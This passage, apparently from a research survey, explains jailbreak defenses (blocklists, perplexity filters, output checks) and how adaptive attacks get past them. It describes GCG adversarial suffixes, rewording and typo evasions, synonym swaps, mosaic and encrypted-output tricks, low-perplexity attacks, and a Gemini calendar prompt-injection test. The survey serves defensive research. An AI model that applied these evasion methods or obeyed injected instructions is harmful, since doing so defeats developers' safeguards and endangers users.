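# Jailbreak defenses built against a single attack, and how adaptive attacks overtook them

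## Jailbreaks, defenses and the first test bed

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. People began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT came out, and from mid-2023 researchers responded with a series of defenses. Many of these relied on some feature of one known family of attacks, such as the appearance of a machine-generated string or the wording of a prompt already in circulation. An attack-specific defense can score very well on the attacks its designers knew about. But if the attack works without that feature, an attacker can remove it and get past the defense.

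### Refusal training and its gaps

Developers first train a chat model to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, from which it also learns how to write objectionable material. They then fine-tune it, using judgments from people and other models, to follow instructions and to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Training the model to decline is called refusal training, and it usually works when someone asks directly for something harmful.

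In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered two explanations for why safety training fails in less obvious cases. The first is that the training goals compete. A model learns to be helpful and to continue text plausibly as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict so that a refusal becomes the unlikely continuation. The second is mismatched generalization. Initial training covers a far wider range of text than refusal training, so a model may understand a request in an odd encoding or format without having learned to decline it. Attacks built on these two ideas worked on more than 96% of the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues tried on the leading models of the day, including GPT-4. They worked on all 32 of the requests that came from a set based on the developers' own safety testing.

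Mismatched generalization matters more for what follows, because a defense trained on collected attacks can have the same gap. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the idea in much the same form, arguing that safety training uses comparatively little data and overfits to the patterns in it. The paper tests this with attacks that combine several techniques, on the hypothesis that a model can resist each technique alone but still fail against the combination.

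Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking. In a jailbreak the user is the adversary, whereas in a prompt injection someone else hides instructions in data the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user's task. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, call this the indirect form and reserve "direct" for users who override an app developer's restrictions. They attribute the weakness to models receiving instructions and data as one undivided stream of text. A jailbreak typically yields material that is dangerous to the public, while an injection targets a particular user's data or accounts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, nevertheless treat both as one adversarial problem when considering how to test a defense.

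### Jailbreaks by hand and by search

People wrote most of the early jailbreaks in ordinary language. They set up a role play, invented a respectable reason for the request, or laid down rules for how the model had to answer. These jailbreaks took ingenuity to write and tended to be brittle.

In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the job. Their algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, leaves the harmful request as it stands and adds a short string after it, the adversarial suffix. The search aims at something quite modest, namely that the model should open its reply with a sentence agreeing to the request. A model that has begun that way tends to go on and answer. If x stands for the request with its suffix and y for the agreeable opening, GCG tries to minimize

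L(x) = −log p(y | x),

which is the same as making that opening as probable as possible. It does so by swapping tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model reads text. The model's gradients give a rough idea of which swaps might lower L. The algorithm tries out a batch of the promising ones, keeps the best, and repeats.

L does not reward fluency, so the search drifts into gibberish. Zou and colleagues offer a plausible guess about why nobody had made such an attack work before. Earlier research on attacking language systems mostly tried to fool text classifiers, where the altered text had to keep its original meaning, so gibberish would have proved nothing. An attack on a chatbot doesn't have that constraint. Some suffixes still contained readable English, and one came close to an explicit request for the opening that the search was trying to elicit.

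The attack succeeded on 99 of 100 requests against Vicuna-7B, an openly available model with seven billion parameters, when it optimized a fresh suffix for each request. A single suffix optimized over 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 other requests, and the same procedure reached 84% on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. The suffixes also worked on commercial models, even though the search had no access to their internals. Across 388 harmful requests, at least one of a handful of suffixes worked on 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Without any suffix, the rates were 8% for GPT-4 and under 2% for the others. Zou and colleagues warn that the GPT-3.5 figure may overstate the method's success, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled the target.

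### Where a defense can sit

A jailbreak defense can act on the input, the model or the output. Input defenses inspect or rewrite the prompt before it reaches the model. Model defenses train the model further against attacks or monitor its internal signals while it computes an answer. Output defenses check the finished answer before the user sees it.

Recent surveys keep roughly this division. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, sorts them into pre-processing, intra-processing and post-processing. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) uses the same three stages but requires that a guardrail leave the target model unmodified. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robustness against jailbreaks, has a separate class for safety instructions that a developer writes into the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation.

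An input filter can use only the prompt, which tempts designers to build it around the features of current attacks. An output check can look for the harmful content itself, whichever prompt produced it. Anwar and colleagues consider output checking a very strong baseline when a usable measure of harm is available, but they add that an attacker may be able to combine individually innocent-looking answers into something harmful.

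### Success rates, access and adaptive testing

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden output. Some papers report its complement, the defense success rate. Both depend on what counts as obtaining the output. Wei and colleagues labeled each answer as a refusal, an on-topic reply or unclear, and did not grade the quality of what the model gave away. Others match the opening words of the answer or train a classifier to judge it, and Anwar and colleagues complain that the lack of a standard makes rates from different papers hard to compare. The rates also depend on how many tries are counted. GCG's success rate on GPT-4 was 46.9% when a request counted as broken if any suffix worked, but 34.5% with the best single suffix.

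A rate also means little without stating what the attacker knew. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's parameters and the details of the defense. With gray-box access, part of the system is hidden, such as the parameters of a filter. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" level for an attacker with no direct access, and Nasr and colleagues split black-box access according to whether the attacker sees the model's probabilities or only its text. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defense that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

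Static and adaptive tests also differ in when the attack is designed. A static test uses attacks fixed before the attacker knew of the defense, typically a published collection of prompts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of that defense and restricted only by the agreed limits on the attacker. If the designers then change their defense, the attacker can examine the new version too. Running an off-the-shelf algorithm does not make a test adaptive, even when the algorithm computes new attack strings. Nasr and colleagues describe this as a common fault in evaluations of language-model defenses, in which researchers run GCG exactly as published against a defense that GCG's inventors had never seen.

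The reason for granting the attacker so much is Kerckhoffs's principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. They assume that the enemy knows how a system works, and make its security depend on a secret key. Carlini and colleagues applied the principle to machine learning. They argue that a designer cannot reasonably expect a defense's algorithm to stay secret, even if the attacker sees only outputs. The designer may keep a small secret, provided that it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Randomness drawn afresh for every input qualifies, but a fixed random value doesn't if an attacker can work it out from the system's outputs.

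They conclude that a defense must pass static tests, but that passing them is very little indication of how it will fare later. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses against adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err), even though the inventors had tried to test them adaptively. The paper concludes that nobody can automate such tests, because each defense needs an attack tuned to it.

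### The test bed of September 2023

Two months after GCG appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested standard ideas from image security against it in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They did not claim to invent new defenses. They tested a filter for improbable text, two ways of rewriting the prompt (paraphrasing it and splitting its tokens differently), and further training on attacks written by people.

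The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a benchmark Zou and colleagues built for GCG. It holds 500 harmful strings that a model should not output and 500 harmful behaviors phrased as instructions. Jain and colleagues optimized the 20-token suffixes over 500 steps on two open models at once, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, keeping to the original attack's computing budget of 513,000 model evaluations. That is 513 evaluations per step on each model, presumably GCG's 512 candidate swaps plus one pass for the gradient.

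They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of about thirty stock refusal phrases. This test is easy to run and repeatable, but it is crude and can err in both directions. A rambling, useless answer counts as a success for the attacker. The list also includes the word "illegal", so a model that gave full instructions and then added that the act was illegal would count as having refused.

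Without any defense, the suffixes succeeded on 79% of requests for Vicuna and 96% for Guanaco. With no suffix, Vicuna still complied with about 5% of the requests and Guanaco with 31%. A defense that only neutralizes the suffix therefore cannot be expected to bring Guanaco much below 31%, and the remaining compliance should not be counted against it.

A defense can also make the model worse at harmless tasks. To measure this, Jain and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. A strong model compares the tested model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and the score is how often the tested model wins. Without a defense, Vicuna won 54% of the time and Guanaco 53%. The researchers also used these instructions to count false positives, the harmless prompts that a filter flags.

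Their assumptions about an attacker's access differed from those customary in image research. They tried white-box attacks on their defenses but regarded white-box robustness as an aspiration. They thought gray-box robustness was the sensible target because companies such as OpenAI keep their parameters secret, and anyone who has a model's parameters can fine-tune the refusals away without needing a jailbreak.

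### Why text looked harder to attack than images

After the experiments, Jain and colleagues thought simple defenses might work better for text than they had for images, mainly because attacks on text require much more computation. An image consists of continuous values, so an attacker can follow the gradient directly, and one gradient computation is sometimes enough. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the gradient only indicates which swaps might work, and the attacker has to test them. They estimated that GCG already required five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on vision models, and a single attack string could take hours on several graphics processors.

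Adapting to a defense makes the search harder still. To get past a filter for odd-looking text, the suffix has to both produce a compliant answer and look normal, which is difficult in a short string of tokens. A longer suffix gives more room but greatly enlarges the search space, so it may not help on a fixed budget. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed limiting the attacker's computation, where image researchers limit the size of the change to the picture. They considered a defense worth having if it greatly increases the computation needed for the search, even if a white-box attacker could beat it in principle. They wrote that text optimizers might or might not improve quickly, and that better ones would put language models back in the position of image classifiers.

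Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard for how much computation an attack should require. They argue that if a cluster of graphics processors can break a defense in 24 hours, computational difficulty does not make that defense secure the way it does a cipher. This standard seems right for an attacker with money and a serious purpose, but perhaps too strict for a company that mainly wants to deter casual misuse.

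The cost argument is weaker because it considers only one way of finding a jailbreak. In the GCG paper, one author reworded by hand the requests on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, allowing 30 seconds for each, and got nearly all of them through. Jain and colleagues partly concede this when they say that a truly adaptive attacker would switch to another kind of change, which for text might mean only another optimizer. They were right about the search itself for some time. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues still found gradient-based text attacks slow, unreliable and not much better than black-box ones. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that automated attacks were still slow and expensive and that skilled people routinely outdid them. They generally recommended methods that work directly on the text over gradient-based search.

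## Blocklists of words and known prompts

A blocklist is a list of words, patterns or whole prompts that a system rejects in its inputs or outputs. It is the simplest jailbreak defense because it requires no training and no analysis of what the text means.

### How a blocklist works

The filter first normalizes the text, typically by converting it to lowercase, replacing look-alike characters with standard ones and removing stray punctuation, so that one entry covers many trivial respellings. It then compares the result with every entry on the list. An entry may be a literal word or phrase, or a regular expression, which is a pattern that matches many strings, such as any text where one word closely follows another. For a long published jailbreak, the designer can store the full text and have the filter count how many word sequences a new prompt shares with it. When something matches, the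 system refuses the request or sends it to a slower check.

Many blocklists check the user's prompt for forbidden words. The image generator Midjourney uses this method, according to *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024). Other lists contain known attack strings, such as jailbreak prompts copied from social media or the suffixes published with GCG. An attack string need not mention a forbidden topic, and the filter blocks it even when the accompanying question is innocent. Designers can also check the model's answer for particular words. *SoK* gives the example of SmoothLLM, a 2023 defense that sends altered copies of a prompt to the model and uses keywords to judge whether an answer amounts to a jailbreak.

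### Blocking published jailbreaks

*SoK* credits rule-based filters with being transparent and needing little computation. If a blocklist refuses something it shouldn't, its owner can find the entry responsible and delete it, which nobody can do with a trained classifier. Adding an entry is just as easy. Blocklists are also useful because most people who use a jailbreak have copied it. Zou and colleagues found single suffixes that worked on most of the requests they tried, and one entry would block every verbatim copy of such a suffix, but it would not stop someone who can run the search again to get a new one.

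OpenAI may have blocked published jailbreaks in this way in late 2023. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested 55 jailbreak prompts shared online on three versions of GPT-3.5, combining each prompt with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. The average attack success rate was 68.5% on the March version and 67.1% on the June version, then fell to 10.3% on the November 6 version, where 39 of the 55 prompts had success rates below 10%.

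Without any jailbreak prompt, all three versions of the model answered about 41% of the questions, so the model had not become stricter about the questions themselves. (The set included legal advice and political lobbying, which the model had never resisted much.) By November, adding a known jailbreak prompt made an answer much less likely than asking the question directly. The model refused even "what is the result of 1 + 1" when the researchers attached the disabled prompts to it. They inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. Further training on the published prompts could have produced the same behavior, so the experiment doesn't establish that OpenAI used a literal list. It does show that recognizing known prompts can work well against people who copy them.

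A blocklist can also catch some prompts that aren't verbatim copies. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write regular expressions from just one successful example of each of up to six jailbreak strategies. Another model generated up to 1,000 imitations of each example, and the first model refined its expressions until they caught the examples and imitations without blocking a fixed set of harmless prompts. On new attacks that used the same strategies, the expressions cut the success rate more than 15-fold, averaged over three target models. This is impressive for pattern matching, but automated attack tools probably reuse a good deal of wording, which makes their prompts easier to match than an inventive person's.

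Peng and colleagues think that responding to jailbreaks after they happen suits misuse in which each successful attack does little damage. This approach may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious harm, because an attack has to succeed before defenders have an example to learn from.

### Many strings with one meaning

A string filter compares characters, but the model responds to their meaning, so a user can get past the filter by replacing a listed word with a synonym. The designer can add the synonym to the list, but blocking translations requires repeating the whole list in every language the model reads. Encodings are even harder to block because the filter has to decode the text before comparing it, so the designer must have anticipated the encoding. Wei and colleagues had already found that models understand formats in which they never learned to refuse. If the user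 splits a request across several messages, each message may contain nothing worth listing.

The safeguard in the November version of GPT-3.5 was vulnerable to much smaller changes. *Do Anything Now* reworded the jailbreak prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, asking a language model to paraphrase them, and adding random typos. Depending on the method, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%. Typos in a tenth of its words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Beating the original success rate took fewer than ten rewordings on average. The safeguard also missed some less popular prompts. Three of the 129 tested still succeeded more than 80% of the time without any rewording.

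Liu and colleagues tested whether blocklists for image generators still catch unsafe prompts when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. They wrote a filter based on what was known of commercial ones and tested it on a mix of harmless and unsafe prompts, with one list of 578 forbidden concepts and another of 145. In the first test, the unsafe prompts contained a listed concept outright. In the second, a language model had replaced the concept with a synonym. In the third, a search algorithm had replaced it with text that the image generator's encoder, the component that processes the prompt, treated as equivalent. The table shows the share of prompts each method classified correctly and includes, for comparison, a language model that judged the first set of prompts without a list.

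| How the unsafe prompts expressed the concept | Blocklist, 578 concepts | Blocklist, 145 concepts | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed wording | 80.5% | 89.5% | 74.7% |
| Synonym | 54.9% | 48.2% | 76.4% |
| Optimized text | 58.7% | 49.4% | 86.7% |

Half of the prompts were harmless, so a filter that let everything through would score 50%. The harmless prompts were the same in each test, so the whole drop in accuracy came from unsafe prompts that the filter no longer caught. For the shorter list, overall accuracy fell by 41 points, which means the share of unsafe prompts caught fell by about 83 points. The language model did no worse with synonyms than with the listed words, but it was less accurate than either blocklist on the listed words and took about 0.4 seconds per prompt.

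Liu and colleagues were promoting their own trained detector, and a company that had maintained its list for years would probably have covered more synonyms. But the regular expressions in *Rapid Response* had the same weakness. Peng and colleagues also tested the filters on unseen variants, such as the same strategy with a different encoding. The regular expressions lost considerably more of their effect on these variants than a classifier trained on the same examples did. None of the variants targeted the expressions specifically, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew the method might find ways around it.

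### One string with many meanings

A blocklist also refuses harmless requests when a listed word has an innocent use. A list meant to stop requests about murder might include "kill", but programmers kill frozen processes and gamers kill monsters. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 harmless requests and 10 from people planning a murder, and "kill" appears in 100 of the harmless requests and 4 of the others. The filter would refuse 25 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops.

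The designer now adds "execute" and "terminate" to catch people who avoided the first word. The list stops 7 of the 10 harmful requests, but programmers use both words constantly, and the number of harmless requests refused rises to 450. The two additions stop three more harmful requests but produce 350 more false positives, or about 117 for each. Adding synonyms therefore produces more false positives per harmful request stopped as the list grows, because the designer has usually listed the words that best indicate harm first.

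A filter's mistakes also depend on its matching rule. A filter that looks for "kill" anywhere in the text will find it in "skill" and, if normalization removes the spaces, in "task illustrates". Matching whole words avoids both mistakes but misses "killing" unless the designer lists it separately.

GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a much longer list, with 1,170 words. NYU's *Banned* describes how Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found in 2021 that Copilot checked both prompts and its own suggestions against this list. Besides offensive terms, it included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". He thought some entries were there to spare the company embarrassment. GitHub had stored the words as hashes, scrambled values that don't directly reveal the originals, which made the list hard for outsiders to inspect.

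A list that long can do a lot of damage even if each entry is rare. If each of n words appears independently in a share p of harmless prompts, the share of harmless prompts that the filter blocks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of the 1,170 words occurs in one harmless prompt in 100,000, the filter blocks about 1.2% of harmless prompts. If each occurs in one in 10,000, it blocks 11%. Real words don't occur independently and their frequencies differ enormously, so a few common words will cause most of the mistaken blocks. For Copilot, "gender" seems to have been one of them. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, a discussion thread on GitHub, a user from the fashion industry objected that age and gender are basic categories in that industry's software. Another user suggested disguising the word with a prefix, so honest users were learning to evade the filter.

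Complaints of this kind don't show how often blocklists reject harmless prompts, but the figures in *Latent Guard* allow a rough estimate. The 145-concept list scored below 50% on synonyms, so it must have blocked some harmless prompts as well as missed unsafe ones. Together with its score on the listed wording, this puts its false positive rate between 3.6% and 21%. The test was severe because Liu and colleagues made the harmless prompts by removing the offending concept from unsafe ones, but even a 3.6% rate would annoy a lot of customers.

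### Glukhov and colleagues on filtering by content

The natural remedy is to filter by meaning, usually with a second language model. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that this cannot provide a guarantee either. They describe a filter by the set P of strings it permits; it passes those strings unchanged and replaces any other with a refusal. The rule that defines P can be syntactic, based on characters, such as excluding every string that contains a slur from a given list, or semantic, based on meaning, such as excluding instructions for a crime. A computer can check a syntactic rule exactly.

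The argument starts with computer code. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. No filter can therefore separate harmful programs from harmless ones in all cases. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, but they point to the long struggle to detect viruses as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

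Their next result covers outputs of limited length. Suppose the user asks the model to encode its answer with a reversible transformation g that the filter can't reverse. If an answer x is forbidden, then g(x) should be too, because the user can recover x from it. But for any permitted string and any forbidden one, some reversible transformation turns the forbidden string into the permitted one. Any answer that looks harmless could therefore encode a forbidden one, so a filter that must never be wrong has to block everything or nothing.

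This proof assumes that the model can carry out any transformation the user requests, but the models of 2023 often made errors when they tried. It also allows transformations that no real attacker could specify without already knowing the forbidden answer. A real attacker would have to use a general method such as encryption, and a filter could block encrypted text just because it looks odd. Still, the threat was practical to some degree. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, reports that GPT-4-turbo returned unsafe answers in encrypted form and that other models did not recognize them as harmful.

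Mosaic prompts can evade both string filters and semantic filters. The user asks for harmless components in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. Ransomware, for instance, consists of functions that each have legitimate uses. In principle, even a filter that permits only two different answers would leak, because the user could treat them as 0 and 1 and extract a forbidden text bit by bit. The attack only helps users who know how the parts fit together, and it gives nothing new to someone who asks for a text one letter at a time, because that person already has the text.

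These are worst-case results, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers may not reliably find the cases that no filter can decide. They do not consider defenses that monitor the model's internal signals, and the result about encoded answers does not cover a filter that sees the prompt together with the answer. Although the argument rules out a guarantee, filtering by meaning may still work much better than filtering by string, as the synonym test in *Latent Guard* suggests.

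For cases that need a guarantee, Glukhov and colleagues propose matching strings against a fixed list of approved outputs instead of banned ones. The provider blocks everything not on the list. This is safe if the provider has also checked what users could build by combining approved outputs, but it removes most of what a general-purpose chatbot can do. Glukhov and colleagues also recommend access controls, which limit the tools and data that untrusted text can reach.

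### What providers use

Companies disclose little about their filters. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from October 2023, lists text blocklists for its image generator alongside trained classifiers and a step in which ChatGPT rewrites the user's prompt. OpenAI based the entries partly on its experience with the previous version and on early users' behavior. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* reported that in a test with 500 synthetic prompts, the combination of blocklists, rewriting and an output classifier reduced the number of images of public figures to zero. The test didn't isolate the blocklists' contribution. OpenAI's testers had also found some phrasings that got past the protections.

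In 2024, Liu and colleagues concluded from public information that Midjourney and its competitor Leonardo.ai also used blocklists. In June 2025, *SoK* still listed rule-based matching among the main guardrail techniques, along with trained classifiers and language models used as judges. It is hard to tell from outside how much current commercial systems rely on rule-based matching.

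## Perplexity filters

A blocklist can stop only suffixes that someone has already listed. Anyone able to run GCG can produce new ones, but they will still look like gibberish. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a prompt is, and rejects prompts that score too high. The simplest version needs no examples of attacks, so it can catch a suffix nobody has seen before.

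### How the filter scores a prompt

A language model reads text from left to right and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how well these predictions fit the tokens that do come next. For a text x of t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp[−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)],

where the sum runs over all t tokens and p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. The term −log p is the model's surprise at one token, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 5% carries about 3 nats of surprise, and one with a probability of 1 in 8,100 carries 9. Perplexity is the average surprise converted back from logarithms. If a text has a perplexity of 20, the model found it as hard to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens.

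Any language model can supply the probabilities. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019. Jain and colleagues used whichever chat model the filter was protecting, which can add almost no computation because that model must process the prompt anyway.

The plain filter compares the perplexity of the whole prompt with a fixed threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so every such request passed, and the filter rejected attacks only because of their suffixes. This choice is sensible for an experiment, but it ties the threshold to one set of short English instructions, which affected the false positives.

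### Long prompts and short ones

Averaging over the whole prompt makes the same attack harder to detect in a longer prompt. Suppose a request has 20 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each and the attacker adds 20 gibberish tokens at 9 nats each. The average is 6 nats, so the perplexity is e⁶, or about 403, compared with about 20 for the request alone. If the same 20 gibberish tokens are in a prompt of 400 tokens, the average falls to (380 × 3 + 20 × 9)/400 = 3.3 nats, and the perplexity to about 27. A threshold low enough to catch that prompt would also reject a lot of normal writing.

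Jain and colleagues' second filter avoids this dilution. It cuts the prompt into short consecutive windows, computes the perplexity of each, and rejects the prompt if any window scores too high. In the example, a 10-token window inside the gibberish still scores e⁹, or about 8,100, no matter how much ordinary text surrounds it. A run of 20 gibberish tokens always contains at least one complete window. A run of 5 fills at most half a window, and a window that is half ordinary text scores only 403 again. Shorter attack strings are therefore harder for a windowed filter to detect. The designer could shorten the window, but then a single rare name in a harmless prompt would raise its window's perplexity more.

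*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a method that classifies each token separately. Because a single improbable token may only be part of an unusual surname, the method also considers neighboring tokens and favors unbroken runs of suspicious ones. It can also display the results as a heatmap over the prompt, which would help people review what the filter rejected.

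Very short prompts cause the opposite problem. A few tokens of algebra might average 8 nats per token and score nearly 3,000 even though they contain no attack. Alon and Kamfonas found that single words and short phrases often scored high, especially if they contained foreign words, formulas, code, misspellings or odd symbols. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. But those prompts were mostly very short, whereas a GCG prompt is fairly long because the suffix follows a complete request.

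They therefore trained a classifier on two numbers, the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. The classifier combines many small decision trees and can learn a rule such as "reject high perplexity unless the prompt is very short". Adding length reduces false positives on short prompts. It does little about dilution, which the window addresses, because a 400-token prompt with a perplexity of 27 looks ordinary for its length.

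### First results against GCG

The filters stopped nearly every prompt GCG produced. Jain and colleagues tested them on five open chat models. The plain filter let through 1% of the attacked prompts for one model and none for the other four. The windowed filter blocked all of them.

Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG's published code against Vicuna for 67 harmful requests and collected about 1,400 prompts, which took 50 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Nearly 90% of these prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All scored above 200 once they excluded prompts that still contained the search's starting string, a row of exclamation marks that had no effect on a model. For comparison, they gathered about 175,000 ordinary prompts, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and requests for code.

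On prompts held back for testing, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people, even though it had trained on others from the same collection. The human-written jailbreaks consisted of normal sentences and had about the same perplexity as any other text. The classifier had learned to recognize only the output of one search algorithm.

The result for machine-made attacks also needs qualification. The dataset had about 20 suffixes for each of only 67 requests, so the test prompts probably repeated requests from the training prompts. Alon and Kamfonas also counted every prompt meant as an attack, without checking whether it worked. This makes sense for a company that wants to spot malicious users, but it doesn't show whether the few attacks that got past the filter were dangerous. They ran GCG with its default settings, so this was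 a static test. They expected that an attacker could lower the perplexity by changing the settings, and acknowledged that their method would be irrelevant to attacks with the same perplexity as human text.

### False alarms

Jain and colleagues ran the harmless AlpacaEval instructions through both filters. Averaged over the five models, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of the instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The rate varied a lot with the model that supplied the probabilities. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% with ChatGLM and 16% with Guanaco.

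These rates are worse than they seem because attacks are rare. If a service receives a million harmless prompts and 100 attacks, and the plain filter catches every attack, it also flags about 62,900 harmless prompts. A reviewer would then have to read about 630 flagged prompts for each attack.

Alon and Kamfonas reported far fewer errors, though they expressed them through the F2 score. This score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and gives more weight to catching attacks:

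F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP),

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. Without the human-written jailbreaks, the classifier scored 99.1%. With 355 attacks caught and 4 missed, that leaves room for at most one false alarm. Their score with the human-written prompts included, 94.2%, fits exactly one. The test set contained roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts, so the classifier's false positive rate was about 0.004%.

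By the same arithmetic, the plain filter's score of 87.0% on these prompts, with a threshold of 400, implies no more than about 270 false alarms, or 1% of the ordinary prompts. That is much less than the 6.3% in the other experiment. The difference probably comes from the choice of harmless prompts and from the threshold, since even the least predictable AdvBench request is a tidy English instruction. At a rate of 1%, false alarms would still outnumber the 100 attacks in a million prompts by 100 to 1.

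At one error in 26,000, the two-number classifier would produce about 40 false alarms in the same million. But a rate estimated from one observed error is very uncertain, and two thirds of the ordinary prompts came from a single dataset that also supplied training examples. Alon and Kamfonas wanted more data that reflected how people use chatbots. A user who pastes in a long table of figures, for example, would produce the combination of length and high perplexity that the classifier associates with an attack.

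Jain and colleagues called filtering by perplexity alone heavy-handed and thought no service could accept turning away about one user request in ten. They suggested sending flagged prompts to another defense instead, or using the flags to help identify malicious users. In either case, a false alarm adds some computation or a log entry, and the user still gets an answer.

### The first adaptive test

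Jain and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who knew about the filter could get past it. They added low perplexity as a second goal for GCG, but the search had great difficulty producing text that both looked normal and jailbroke the model. With a weight of 0.1 on the new goal, the attacks almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. At that weight, the attacks worked about as often as a harmful request with no suffix, and a larger weight made them even less effective.

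Shortening the suffix helped the attacker. With 10 tokens instead of 20, the attacks succeeded 52% of the time without a filter, and 32% passed a filter with a 10-token window. The two rates were reported separately, but if they were independent, about 17% of attempts would both pass the filter and succeed. The attacker would then have gained nothing from optimizing the suffix, because direct requests without one, which pass the filter by design, had worked 18% of the time on average across Vicuna and Guanaco.

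This result was encouraging, and unusual in a field where adaptive attacks tend to succeed. But it showed only that a modified GCG failed with the computation allowed, which could mean either that the filter was strong or that the search was weak. The human-written jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas's filter missed had already shown that text can read normally and still jailbreak a model, so attackers only had to find a way to generate such text automatically.

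### Attacks that read like ordinary text

*AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2023) presented an automated attack whose prompts were readable, jailbroke common models and had lower perplexity than typical harmless prompts. No threshold can separate such attacks from normal use, because a filter strict enough to reject them would also reject most harmless prompts.

Later experiments show that the filter recognizes GCG's output well but has almost no effect on attacks that produce more natural text. *Less Diverse, Less Safe (2025)* pooled prompts from GCG and three such attacks, scored them with a modern open model, and removed the 20% with the highest perplexity. The counts imply that each attack contributed 1,040 prompts and that the filter removed 832. Of those, 827 came from GCG and 5 from the other three attacks combined.

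*One Leak Away (2025)* tested a filter that rejected any prompt with a perplexity above 150, as measured by the model under attack. Without a defense, the attack succeeded between 62.6% and 89.0% of the time across fine-tuned versions of eight open models. With the filter, all eight success rates were the same to one decimal place, so it apparently blocked no prompt that would otherwise have succeeded. The threshold was lower than any that Alon and Kamfonas had tried, although perplexities from different models are not strictly comparable.

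Attackers can also use suffixes that aren't gibberish. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) tested a published perplexity filter against GCG suffixes and its own low-perplexity suffixes. The filter cut the success rate of the GCG suffixes from 64.7% to 1.0%, but that of the low-perplexity suffixes only from 76.9% to 76.0%.

### Google's test on Gemini

The most thorough comparison of perplexity filters with other defenses is Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, May 2025). The researchers tested prompt injections in which an attacker hid instructions in a calendar event to make Gemini 2.0 disclose the user's passport number. The filter scored the perplexity of the retrieved text, and the researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless text.

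The evaluation used three automated attacks. TAP and Actor Critic write persuasive instructions in ordinary language. Beam Search adds a string of random tokens to such instructions, which makes it similar to GCG. The static test used attacks optimized against undefended Gemini, while the adaptive test used attacks optimized against Gemini with the defense running.

The table also includes the user instruction classifier, the strongest defense tried. A separate model receives the user's request and Gemini's proposed action, but not the retrieved text, and checks whether the action makes sense. All figures are attack success rates.

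| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter, static | Perplexity filter, adaptive | User instruction classifier, static | User instruction classifier, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100.0% | 99.8% | 62.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
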